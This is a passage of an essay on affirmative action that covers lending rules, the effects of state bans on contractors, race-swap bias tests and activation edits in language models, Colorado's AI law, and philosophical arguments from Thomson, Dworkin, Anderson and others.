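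The restrictions apply to any programme that a for-profit lender offers or joins, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). A charity's loan fund is exempt unless it partners with a bank. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) argues that the rule "practically eliminates" for-profit programmes for historically underserved groups. Banks can still lend on easier terms to people with low incomes or in poor neighbourhoods, since neither is a protected trait, but those loans would reach different borrowers.

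Under the same rule, the lending statute does not prohibit neutral policies just because they have unequal effects. Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether courts will accept this reading. If they do, a large racial gap in loan approvals will not by itself prove a violation of the statute, nor will it allow a for-profit lender to respond with a race-based programme.

Discrimination in lending can also affect contracting. If banks turn down minority contractors, those firms stay small, and a disparity study that controls for firm size leaves them out. A city would then find little to remedy in its own contracts, and a bank that wanted to make amends could not use race to do so.

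### What happened after state bans

Evidence about what these programmes achieved comes from states that ended them. *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?* (Rosa, 2026) uses confidential Census Bureau business records. The study covers 2003 to 2017 and bans in Michigan, Nebraska, Arizona, New Hampshire and Oklahoma.

Rosa measured how the gap between firms owned by minorities or women and other contractors changed after a ban, then subtracted the change in the same gap in states without bans. If the gap widened by 12 percentage points in states with bans and by 2 points elsewhere, for instance, the estimated effect would be 10 points. Economists call this a triple-differences design. Simply comparing minority firms before and after a ban could mistake the effect of a recession for the effect of the ban.

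Five years after an affirmative action ban, employment at firms owned by minorities or women had fallen 10.9 percent relative to other contractors. Rosa found the largest drop among Black-owned contractors, at 18.8 percent, and no statistically detectable effect for other racial groups. The firms were no more likely to close, but about 35 fewer new ones entered the market each year. The largest minority- and women-owned contractors shrank by 13.2 percent, while smaller ones did not change in size.

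This is fairly good evidence that the programmes had been helping Black-owned firms, though the estimates may overstate the effect. The design assumes that, without the bans, the gaps would have changed in the same way in both sets of states. Michigan's ban came in 2006, shortly before the recession and the collapse of much of its car industry. If those events hit Black-owned contractors unusually hard, the estimates would include some of the resulting losses as effects of the ban. Other contractors may also have grown by taking over work that the affected firms lost, which would make the relative decline larger than the number of jobs those firms lost.

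The results do not show whether the programmes were correcting for discrimination. Black-owned firms would shrink after a ban whether the programmes had been protecting them from biased buyers or giving them more work than they would have won in a fair market. The finding about size does count against the defence that the programmes helped firms kept small by discrimination, because they did little for those firms if the benefits went mostly to larger ones.

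The fall in new firms also complicates later disparity studies. A ban that discourages minority owners from starting businesses reduces their share of available firms, which lowers the benchmark for their share of city spending in the next study. The disparity ratio could then rise towards 1 even while minority firms' share of the city's spending was falling.

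## Testing AI systems by swapping race

Researchers can have a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, decide the same application thousands of times, while they can rarely get an employer or a bank to do so even twice. They submit an application, change the applicant's name or stated race, submit it again, and count any consistent difference in the answers as bias. This is a nearly pure attribute-flip test because the researcher controls every word of the application, though a name still signals more than race.

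### An early test of one model

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write short descriptions of decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a visa or admit a student, and kept the 70 that were well constructed. Each ended in a yes-or-no question, and yes was always the better answer for the person. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts. In another set of prompts, they used a name to suggest the person's race and gender.

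They then compared the model's probability of answering yes with its probability for a 60-year-old white man. On their scale, zero means no discrimination, and a score of 1 would raise a 50 percent chance of a yes to 73 percent.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effect was much smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and for Black-sounding names it was not statistically significant. Tamkin and colleagues speculated that the people who rated the model's answers during training may have had unusual preferences, or that training against racism may have taught the model to favour certain groups in general.

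They also tried adding instructions to the prompts. One began "I do not believe in or support affirmative action" and said that it should not affect the decision. Two others worked especially well. One told the model to avoid discriminating either for or against historically disadvantaged groups, and the other asked it to imagine the same profile with all protected characteristics deleted. Each cut the average score to about 0.15 and left most decisions much as they were. Asking a model to imagine a redacted profile comes close to stating the removable-attribute view.

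Tamkin and colleagues did not take a side on affirmative action. They described their instructions as a "dial" that companies and governments could use to control how much a model discriminates. But their scale is less neutral than this suggests, because it counts any preference as discrimination, including one an organisation chose on purpose.

### Hiring tests with more realistic detail

Later work found that such instructions are fragile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real résumés from the technology sector and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With a bare prompt, the warnings worked, and the models recommended interviews for Black and white applicants at nearly the same rate.

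Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. Three leading commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

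Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting Meta's language about diversity made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not explain the gaps either. In one test, changing the applicant's race or gender changed the decision on 63 résumés, but neither trait appeared in the model's explanations.

The closest comparable study from 2026 is much larger. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. They copied the design of a field experiment in which large American companies had favoured white-sounding names by 1.6 percentage points. These are four of the results:

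| Model | Released | Gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | no clear gap |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black-sounding names, two of them only weakly, and four showed no clear gap. The direction matches what Karvonen and Marks found, but the gaps are smaller, perhaps because the prompts contained little about the employer beyond its name and the job.

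However, not every study finds an effect in the same direction. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which a GPT model gave lower scores to Black men. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which ties and the order of the options mattered about as much as the demographic differences being studied.

An average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent of the total. The figures imply that about 1,460 of those pairs favoured the white name, which is why the net gap was only 3 points. A model with no average gap could still fail a counterfactual fairness test for many applicants. But replacing one white name with another might also change some answers, so we can't attribute all the changes to race.

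Keita and colleagues published the newest test in November 2026. They gave five models, most of them older, 2,484 résumés that signalled race through affiliations and languages as well as names. The gaps in estimated salary between racial groups varied more from model to model than the gaps between men and women.

Keita and colleagues also checked whether models could tell which group an applicant was meant to belong to. Four models recognised Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants almost every time, but recognised white applicants in only 8 percent of cases, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Some comparisons between a Black and a white version may therefore really be between an applicant whose race is obvious and one whose race is unknown. The researchers treat a gap as evidence that a model responds to the cues they added, not as proof of discrimination.

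### Removing race from a model's internal activity

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activity. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates at each of its layers. We can picture an activation as a point in a space where features of the text often correspond to directions. The point's position along one direction, for example, may reflect whether the text describes a Black or a white person.

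To find this direction, Karvonen and Marks used the prompts from Tamkin and colleagues. They averaged the activations for prompts about white people, did the same for prompts about Black people, and subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gave a direction u of length 1 for each layer. They then changed every activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the activation's position along the race direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the white average is 6 and the Black average is 2, the edit moves every activation to 4 along that direction and leaves its position in all other directions unchanged. They did the same for gender.

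The edit requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers tested it on four open models. It reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

The edit also worked on résumés without names. When Karvonen and Marks added a college alumni network to the résumés, models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of this gap, although its race direction came from prompts unrelated to colleges. So hiding names is not enough to hide race, and a model seems to represent race similarly whether it infers it from a name or a college.

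Karvonen and Marks removed something closer to perceived race than to race itself. Given Maya's file, an edited model would no longer respond to the fact that she is Black, but the file would still contain a score that discrimination had lowered. The edit helps a model pass an attribute-flip test, but it restores none of the points she lost to discrimination, which a total-effect test would count.

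It is also unclear how much the edit removes besides race. The direction captures whatever the model associates with the words "Black" and "white", which may include associations with income or neighbourhood. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised the same possibility about prosecutors. A general knowledge exam would probably not show whether the edit had removed those associations too. The midpoint is halfway between the only two groups in the study, so it does not represent a person without a race.

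### When ignoring race gives the wrong answer

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that a model which always treats groups alike will sometimes be wrong. They reviewed 37 benchmarks (sets of test questions) for fairness in language models, and 32 rewarded ignoring differences between groups. One was the benchmark by Tamkin and colleagues, which includes 70 decisions. In one of them, the model decides whether someone should go on a date with a person, and it fails if that person's age or gender affects its answer.

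*How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'* (Thakur, 2026) gives the example of Facebook's AI tools, which reportedly treated hate speech the same whether its targets were white or Black, although the abuse of people of colour was more severe.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four benchmarks are factual, with questions such as which applicants a synagogue may restrict its search to when it hires an executive director. The other four depend on values, and one of these is about affirmative action. One of its questions is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans or white Americans as management analysts, or neither. Wang and colleagues count "Black Americans" as correct because the job is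 well paid and Black Americans are underrepresented in it.

The first score, difference awareness, is how often a model answers correctly when a question calls for distinguishing between groups. The second, contextual awareness, falls when the model also distinguishes between groups where it should not. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 200 of 1,000 that do not. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

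Wang and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-4o and a small version of Gemma-2 scored nearly perfectly on two popular older benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Instructions to be unbiased, including one from Tamkin and colleagues, lowered models' difference awareness in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might now say that neither sex was. Telling models to pay attention to group differences had the opposite effect, and they began to draw distinctions where they should not.

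The factual results are a strong objection to training models to ignore race everywhere, because a model that misstates the law or the make-up of an occupation is wrong. The affirmative action benchmark measures agreement with the view that affirmative action is needed to correct for past discrimination in employment, so it can't show that a model is wrong in the same way. Wang and colleagues say this and invite users to choose only the benchmarks whose values they share. An opponent of affirmative action could keep the same questions and mark "neither" as correct.

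### A preference nobody chose

We can accept this objection and still want a model to ignore race when it screens job applicants. A model can accurately report that Black Americans are underrepresented among management analysts without giving a Black applicant a better chance of an interview. Karvonen and Marks worded the instruction to treat applicants equally in four different ways, and the models favoured Black applicants anyway.

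Supporters of affirmative action also have reason to dislike this kind of preference. When a university runs a programme, someone decides its aim and size and can be asked to defend them. Nobody decided that Mistral Small should favour Black applicants by 11 points when its prompt included information about Meta. The preference depended on details of the prompt, and an employer that relied on it could find it missing or reversed in the next model. The employer might also be breaking the law unknowingly.

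Gao and colleagues go further and conclude that a screener that favours either group "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment". That is a fair criticism of a preference the employer never asked for, but condemning a preference the employer has openly adopted requires something like the colour-blind principle. A race-swap test gives the same result in both cases, so an auditor would also need to find out what the employer told the model to do.

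An employer that asks for no racial preference is still choosing a baseline for judging applicants. A model that ignored race would probably give lower ratings to the Black applicants in Bohren and colleagues' experiment who had less work experience because of earlier discrimination, and a race-swap test would not detect this.

### Colorado's exemption

A 2024 Colorado law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the law exempted systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could apparently have used AI to advertise a job to more Black engineers, but it is less clear whether the exemption would have covered using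 AI to choose among applicants.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued on 9 April 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported. It argued that the law violated free speech and was too vague, among other things. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, xAI also argued that the exemption wrote racial classifications into law without a compelling reason, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause.

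The federal government joined the suit on 24 April with two equal protection arguments, one of which was that the law authorised discrimination. According to the complaint, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, the exemption allowed "what would otherwise be illegal" discrimination if the purpose was to increase diversity. The complaint also treated redressing historical discrimination as a separate exemption. The wording that Jenner & Block quotes suggests a narrower reading, in which the law exempts only expanding a pool for either purpose.

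The other argument was that the law compelled discrimination. The Justice Department said that requiring companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups would push them to take race into account. That can happen, as with the insurer in the red car example, which had to know drivers' race to price their risk fairly. But a company can sometimes reduce a gap without considering any applicant's race, by dropping a requirement that has little to do with the job.

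Colorado repealed the law on 14 May, before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but requires companies to disclose information and keep records. The replacement also drops all references to "algorithmic discrimination", according to The Machine Herald (2026), so there is no longer a duty for the exemption to limit. An employer that uses AI to widen its applicant pool now has to rely on ordinary civil rights law.

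The new law does not let companies use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In October 2026, its enforcement was suspended and xAI's lawsuit was continuing, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

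### Federal policy on bias in AI

Federal officials now discourage companies from adjusting AI systems to meet state rules on bias. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warns in a proposed policy statement that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration was still citing Colorado's repealed law in July.

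The phrase "alter or steer" suggests that a model has a natural output, which is doubtful. Developers shape a model's answers throughout training, and the race-swap tests found that some models favoured white applicants and others favoured Black applicants. A developer could leave either preference in place without steering the model to satisfy a state government, but an employer using that model might still violate federal employment law.

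Employers and vendors also face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against all three groups.

There seems to be no documented case of a fairness audit leading an institution to end a remedial programme. Harvard and Houston lost their programmes in court, and a federal rule ended those of for-profit lenders. The regressions in the Harvard case are the closest example, but SFFA commissioned its analysis for a lawsuit against a policy it already opposed.

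## Judging whether unequal treatment is wrong

Supporters and opponents of affirmative action can agree on every number a counterfactual fairness test produces and still disagree about whether a programme is wrong. Most of their arguments date from the 1970s, when federal hiring goals reached university campuses and philosophers took up the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arguments have not changed much since. Several of them also rely on counterfactuals, but these usually imagine the world without an injustice or a prejudice and don't change anyone's race.

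### Compensation for past wrongs

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Preferential Hiring* (1973) defended preferences for Black people and women in university hiring as a way for the community to make amends for excluding them. Thomson focused on choices between equally qualified candidates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson thought it "not entirely inappropriate" that white men should bear the burden.

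A year earlier, Bernard Boxill had published *The Morality of Reparation*, one of several essays prompted by the Black Manifesto. The manifesto argued that slavery and discrimination had unjustly taken enormous economic advantages from Black Americans. It won little popular support but started a scholarly debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations*.

Boxill argues from three stories about a stolen bicycle, which Oxford University Press summarises for students. In the first, Dick steals Tom's bicycle and must return it and admit he did wrong. In the second, Dick gives the stolen bicycle to Harry, who has done nothing wrong but must still return it. In the third, Tom dies and leaves the bicycle to an heir, so Harry must give it to the heir. Boxill thinks white Americans are in Harry's position. According to course notes from Pomona College, they have inherited,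 perhaps innocently, resources that should have gone to Black Americans.

Boxill's argument about the stolen bicycle supports payments more directly than preferences in admissions, because nobody took a medical school place from the applicant's great-grandparents. It also assumes that white people today still hold the gains from past wrongs. The chapter *Compensatory Justice* calls it "far from obvious" that people now benefit, on balance, from distant wrongs, but it also points out that a debt need not depend on a gain. A surgeon who carelessly removes the wrong kidney owes the patient compensation even without having profited. If so, the clearest debtor is the government, which protected slavery and segregation and still exists. A rejected applicant might ask, though, why they should be denied a place because of the government's debt.

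### People who would not otherwise exist

To work out how much someone is owed for a wrong, we need to know how they would have fared without it. Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Black Reparations*, defined full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the wrong had never happened.

This comparison works well enough for Maya, the invented applicant, because we can imagine her at better schools. It doesn't work for slavery, which affected who met whom and had children. Without slavery, many of the people now seeking compensation would never have been born. *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* explains that no possible world contains these people but not slavery, so the comparison cannot measure their injury or even show that they have one.

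According to *Compensation for Historic Injustices* (Cohen, 2009), Boxill and George Sher have each answered that failing to repair an injustice is a further wrong. Suppose that in 1866 the government owed $1,000 in unpaid wages to a freed couple who already had a daughter. She existed whether or not the government paid, and its failure to pay made her childhood poorer, so she has a claim of her own. When she has children, the government's continued failure to pay harms them in the same way.

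This answer solves the problem of existence but may shrink the debt. If each generation would have passed on half of any payment, the daughter lost $500, her child $250 and her grandchild $125. Interest would increase the debt, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Treating the unpaid wages as an inheritance avoids this calculation. Tom's heir can claim the bicycle without showing how the heir's own life would have gone if Dick had never stolen it.

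Under both answers, the claim belongs to descendants of enslaved people, not to Black Americans as such. A university that gives the same plus to a recent immigrant from Nigeria needs a different justification. The most obvious one is discrimination during the applicant's own life, which doesn't raise the non-existence problem. Maya's example describes that kind of disadvantage too, so the problem weakens the case for reparations much more than the case for affirmative action.

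### Restoring a fair competition

Sher's own 1975 defence of preferences is narrower than Thomson's. On this view, a preference offsets the disadvantage that discrimination has caused someone in this competition, rather than compensating them for all the harm discrimination has done them. Maya should therefore get back the 8 points she lost, and an applicant who lost no points should get no preference.

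This is close to what a total-effect test requires, and it has the same difficulty, which is that nobody can observe how many points each applicant lost. Sher objected to blanket preferences for that reason, since they give the same help to people with very different backgrounds.

Justice Brennan made a similar argument about a rejected white applicant, Allan Bakke, who sued the medical school at Davis over the sixteen places it reserved for minority students. Brennan thought it reasonably likely that Bakke would not have qualified in a world without pervasive racial discrimination, even if the school had reserved no places. This is plausible if minority applicants would have won at least sixteen places in such a world. At most 84 would then have been left for everyone else, and Bakke had already failed to win one of the 84 open places. The argument assumes that the white applicants would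 have ranked in the same order. It also does little to show whether the sixteen students admitted to the reserved places were the ones who would have won places in that world.

James Rachels conceded in 1978 that preferences might be unjust to some white applicants, but thought that having no preferences would be unjust to Black applicants. If every policy treats some people unfairly, it matters how unfair each one is. Estimates of how far discrimination lowered applicants' scores can therefore inform the moral argument, but they cannot settle whether anyone should correct for that effect.

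### Equal treatment and treatment as an equal

In *The DeFunis Case* (1976), an essay in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared two rejected law school applicants. The University of Texas turned away Sweatt, who was Black, in 1945 because state law allowed only white students. The University of Washington turned away Marco DeFunis in 1970, although it would have admitted a Black applicant with the same grades and scores. Both decisions fail an attribute-flip test. Dworkin wanted to explain why only the first was unjust.

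Dworkin distinguished the right to equal treatment from the right to treatment as an equal. The first is a right to the same share of something, such as one vote each. The second is a right to the same concern and respect as everyone else. If a parent has one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other uncomfortable, flipping a coin to decide who gets it would give the children equal chances but would not show them equal concern.

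Dworkin argued that nobody has a right to equal treatment in the distribution of law school places, because any standard puts somebody at a disadvantage. Selecting by intelligence disadvantages less intelligent applicants, but we accept it because society needs intelligent lawyers. DeFunis had a right to have the school take his loss as seriously as anyone else's. But the school could do that and still decide that the benefits of having more Black lawyers outweighed his loss.

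Texas might have offered the same defence. In 1945 its commercial law firms would have lost clients by hiring Black lawyers, so training only white lawyers might have helped the state's economy. Dworkin replied that this benefit depended on prejudice. If officials count people's wishes about how others should fare, as well as their wishes for themselves, Sweatt's interests count for less because his neighbours despise him. A policy that burdens the targets of widespread prejudice is therefore unfair unless the same burden would have been justified without the prejudice.

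Dworkin's test is also counterfactual, but it removes contempt from the scenario instead of race. Without prejudice against Black people, the argument for an all-white law school in Texas fails. The argument for Washington's programme does not seem to depend on contempt for white people, or for Jews like DeFunis. But an analyst cannot find contempt in a table of grades and decisions, and needs evidence about an institution's reasons and about what its predicted benefits depend on.

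Dworkin's view may also protect individuals too little. A letter to The New York Review of Books about the Bakke case objected that Bakke had a right to be judged on his own merits, even if nobody felt contempt for him. Dworkin can answer that what counts as merit depends on what the school is trying to achieve. But that answer leaves a rejected applicant with little protection against any policy adopted in good faith whose benefits are large enough. Dworkin admitted that preferences might fail to make society more equal, and wanted the debate to focus on whether they worked.

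### The case for integration

In *Integration, Affirmative Action, and Strict Scrutiny*, Elizabeth Anderson (2002) defends affirmative action without claiming that anyone deserves a particular place. She argues that segregation causes inequality now, whether or not past discrimination produced the segregation, because people who live, study and work apart have unequal access to opportunities. She also argues that leaders need to understand the people they govern, and that those who grew up isolated from other racial groups often don't.

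Anderson's figures, though old, show extensive racial segregation in housing and work. In thirty metropolitan areas where most Black Americans lived, 68 percent of Black residents would have had to move in 1980 to be spread evenly across each area. Residential segregation of Black people did not decline as their incomes rose. One survey found that half of all job titles had only white workers. Among white-owned firms in large cities with minority residents, 58 percent had no minority employees.

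Anderson's argument fits what colleges do better than the usual appeal to diversity. Universities and large companies told the Supreme Court that racially mixed classes were essential to a good education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, if so, a college with almost no white students must educate its students badly. Spelman, a historically Black college, enrolled one white student among 2,097 in 2017, and few people would conclude that its education is bad. Anderson can explain why a selective college should want Black students without relying on any benefit to their classmates' reasoning.

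The case for integration depends on whether admitting Maya helps to connect groups that live apart, so it also requires no estimate of how she would have scored as a white applicant or in a just world. A person's contribution to integration depends on how they live and how others see them, not on their ancestry. Ralph Taylor, who sought minority status after a DNA test, would have contributed very little.

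But much of this justification disappears if students share lecture halls and otherwise keep apart, or if the graduates do not go on to positions of influence. Stephan and Abigail Thernstrom also attribute most segregation to lower incomes and to Black people's own preferences about where to live. Anderson cites other research to reject this explanation, and can reply that segregation does harm whatever its cause. Still, someone who thinks people are entitled to live apart may doubt that universities should try to correct the consequences.

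### Race as a forbidden reason

Opponents of affirmative action often hold that everyone has a right not to lose a public benefit because of race, however much others would gain. The philosopher Lisa Newton wrote in 1973 that preferences for women and Black people violate "the public equality which defines citizenship", just as the earlier discrimination did. Carl Cohen, also a philosopher, accepted that the goals might be very important but thought they still could not justify racial classifications.

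An example in Dworkin's essay shows why someone might want a right this strict. Decades earlier, Harvard's President Lowell had defended a quota on Jewish students by arguing that Harvard should produce leaders and that Jews were less likely to become leaders. The second claim was probably true at the time. Harvard also aimed to train leaders in 2023, and someone who distrusts universities may not want them to judge whose exclusion serves the public.

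Brennan answered that segregation was wrong because it marked Black people as inferior, and that the school at Davis had not marked Bakke that way. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom similarly argued, in a lecture reported in Hamilton College's *Richard Wasserstrom Lectures on the Morality of Affirmative Action*, that past discrimination was wrong mainly because it was part of a pervasive system of disadvantage built on a hateful ideology, and only partly because racial distinctions are arbitrary.

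The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Davis had reserved the sixteen places for poor applicants, Bakke might still have lost out to people with lower scores, but nobody would have said that the school had violated his right to equal protection. Losing a place to someone with lower scores is therefore not enough to make the loss an injustice, though the reason for the loss may still matter. Brennan and Wasserstrom rely on reasons to explain what was wrong with segregation, so they cannot object when Cohen does the same. They have to argue that the bad reason is contempt rather than race itself.

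Cohen also argued that it is always wrong to give an advantage for a physical characteristic irrelevant to the benefit. The encyclopedia replies that relevance depends on the purpose. If a country wants its institutions to be less uniformly white, skin colour becomes relevant to recruitment. This reasoning needs a limit, because Texas also had a purpose for its unequal treatment. Brennan and Dworkin limit it by ruling out purposes that depend on caste or contempt.

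A supporter of the colour-blind principle can accept those limits in theory and still doubt that officials will apply them honestly. Anderson agrees that courts should be sceptical when a state says it is using race for a benign purpose, but argues that they can check by asking whether the programme's design fits that purpose. The disagreement is then partly about how well judges can detect bad motives, which is easier to answer than whether race is intrinsically a bad reason.

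The principle does not require any particular theory of race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Affirmative Action* quotes a passage in which William Bradford Reynolds, who headed civil rights enforcement under President Reagan, denied that people were entitled to preference because of inherited group membership and "immutable characteristics". His wording might suggest a biological view of race. Justice Thomas, agreeing with the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard, wrote that race is a social construct whose categories have often shifted, and he saw this as a reason for institutions to stop using them. Persuading an opponent of affirmative action that society made races may therefore not change the opponent's conclusion.

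### The claims of the best qualified

Alan Goldman made the objection from merit more precise. Goldman argued that rational people choosing rules for their society would want jobs to go to the most competent, because everyone benefits from good work and people should be able to succeed through socially useful effort. On this view, the best qualified candidate has a claim to the job, and preferring someone else would violate it.

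Goldman allowed an exception to the rule of hiring by competence. When opportunities elsewhere in society are unequal, following the rule may compound the injustice. An institution may then depart from it temporarily if doing so will make the rule fairer in future. The rule therefore counts against an affirmative action programme only if the programme does not increase equal opportunity, and judging that requires evidence of what it achieves.

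The objection also leaves open how to measure competence. Justice Douglas sided with DeFunis, but suggested that a law school could give minority applicants' test scores less weight if experience showed that the test was a poorer measure of their ability. His suggestion would justify only the 2 points of Maya's plus that make up for bias in the test, leaving her at 68, below the cutoff of 70. Someone who cares about what applicants can do now would reject her, while someone who accepts Sher's argument would restore all 8 points and admit her.

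Preferential hiring does not have to pass over the best-qualified candidates. Philips describes several kinds that do not lead to less qualified employees, and Thomson's choice between equally good candidates is an obvious case. Breaking a tie by race still fails an attribute-flip test, so failing the test is not evidence that an employer hired someone less qualified.

Nagel (1973), in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination*, disputes that credentials should determine rewards. Nagel argues that preferences are not seriously unjust, because the system they depart from is already unjust, but that justice does not require them either. This argument weakens a rejected applicant's complaint but does not remove it, because people plan their lives around the standards that institutions announce. Even someone who thinks those standards are arbitrary may resent an exception that helps only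 others.

### Who pays and who benefits

Critics of Thomson, including Sher and Goldman, pointed out that preferences help people with good credentials, who are probably the least harmed by past wrongs, and burden young white men, who are probably the least responsible for those wrongs. When Christopher Edley reviewed affirmative action for President Clinton, the discussion kept returning to why a college should prefer the Black son of a successful neurosurgeon to the white son of an Appalachian coal miner.

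This is a serious objection to the compensation argument, and Harvard's practice strengthened it by giving Black applicants from poor families almost no extra credit. Mary Anne Warren's defence of preferences for women offers one reply, that men who lose out have probably gained from discrimination at other times and women who gain have probably suffered from it. But that is a claim about averages, and a college has to judge individual applicants. Sher's version is better, since a surgeon's son may have lost a few points to discrimination even if others lost far more. It would justify only a small plus for him, and perhaps a larger one for the miner's son because of his poverty.

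The example is much less troubling on Anderson's view. If wealthy Black families are as segregated as poor ones, the surgeon's son may contribute to integration as much as anyone. The college is admitting him for that contribution, not as a reward for suffering, so it need not prove that he suffered more.

Supporters of affirmative action still have to justify the loss to the people rejected. Dworkin considers a law school that raises money for scholarships by charging a few students, picked by lot, double tuition. That would be wrong because the school could have spread the cost among everyone able to pay. Dworkin thought DeFunis's loss could not be spread in this way. But a university can often add places or spend more on preparing disadvantaged students before they apply. Dworkin's example gives it a reason to try those measures first, though they are slower and cost more.

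The number of applicants who lose out because of a racial preference is also easy to overstate. Suppose an office with a cutoff of 70 adds 5 points to Black applicants' scores, and that 1,000 white applicants and 50 Black applicants originally scored from 65 to just below 70. Under an attribute-flip test, race decided all 1,050 cases, because each of the white applicants would have been admitted if Black and each of the Black applicants would have been rejected if white. But dropping the bonus would free only 50 places.

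People can count different numbers of victims from the same data, depending on what they think the wrong is. Someone who thinks it is losing a place would count about 50, while someone who thinks it is being judged by a racial standard would count all 1,000 white applicants, including the 950 or more who would have been rejected anyway.

### Stigma and mismatch

Some critics argue that affirmative action harms the people it is meant to help, because preferences may suggest to Black students and everyone else that Black students could not have succeeded without help. Dworkin reported this worry in 1976 and thought it too early to say whether it was right. He also thought that feeling insulted by a policy does not make it unjust unless something else about it is unjust. That seems correct about rights, but stigma can damage people's confidence and careers even when nobody has violated their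 rights. A supporter can answer that a campus with almost no Black students may encourage the same prejudice. Judging which effect is larger requires evidence about attitudes rather than a definition of equality.

According to the mismatch hypothesis, large admissions preferences place students in classes they are underprepared for, so they learn less or drop out more often than they would have elsewhere. To test this, researchers have to estimate how the same student would have done at a less selective school, which is another counterfactual that doesn't change the student's race.

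In 2004 Richard Sander published the best-known evidence for mismatch. He found that close to half of Black law students were in the bottom tenth of their classes. They also dropped out and failed the bar exam at high rates. Sander estimated that American law schools would produce more Black lawyers if they ignored race. Many researchers disputed his methods and conclusions. One of them, Katherine Barnes, had to withdraw her refutation after reanalysing the data, but others still found the hypothesis unsupported.

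Most of the studies of undergraduates that the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews found evidence against mismatch. William Bowen and Derek Bok found in 1998 that students at better colleges were more likely to graduate and earn a good income, whatever their credentials. Later work by Massey and Mooney found little support for mismatch. Melguizo found that minority students admitted to very selective colleges with somewhat lower scores were more likely to graduate than similar students at non-selective colleges.

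Those comparisons could be too favourable. A selective college may admit a student with modest scores because of strengths that researchers cannot see, and those strengths would also help the student graduate. Even so, by the mid-2010s the evidence gave little reason to think that preferences at selective colleges generally lowered minority students' chances of earning a degree. The evidence on law schools was less settled. Better records from universities would help, but most have been reluctant to release them.

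If mismatch did occur, it would count against large preferences more than small ones. It would also give a college a reason to offer extra teaching, or at least to tell applicants how similar students had done, before abolishing the preference. Some students might prefer a harder course even with a greater risk of failure. The mismatch hypothesis concerns what is good for these students, so their judgment should carry some weight.

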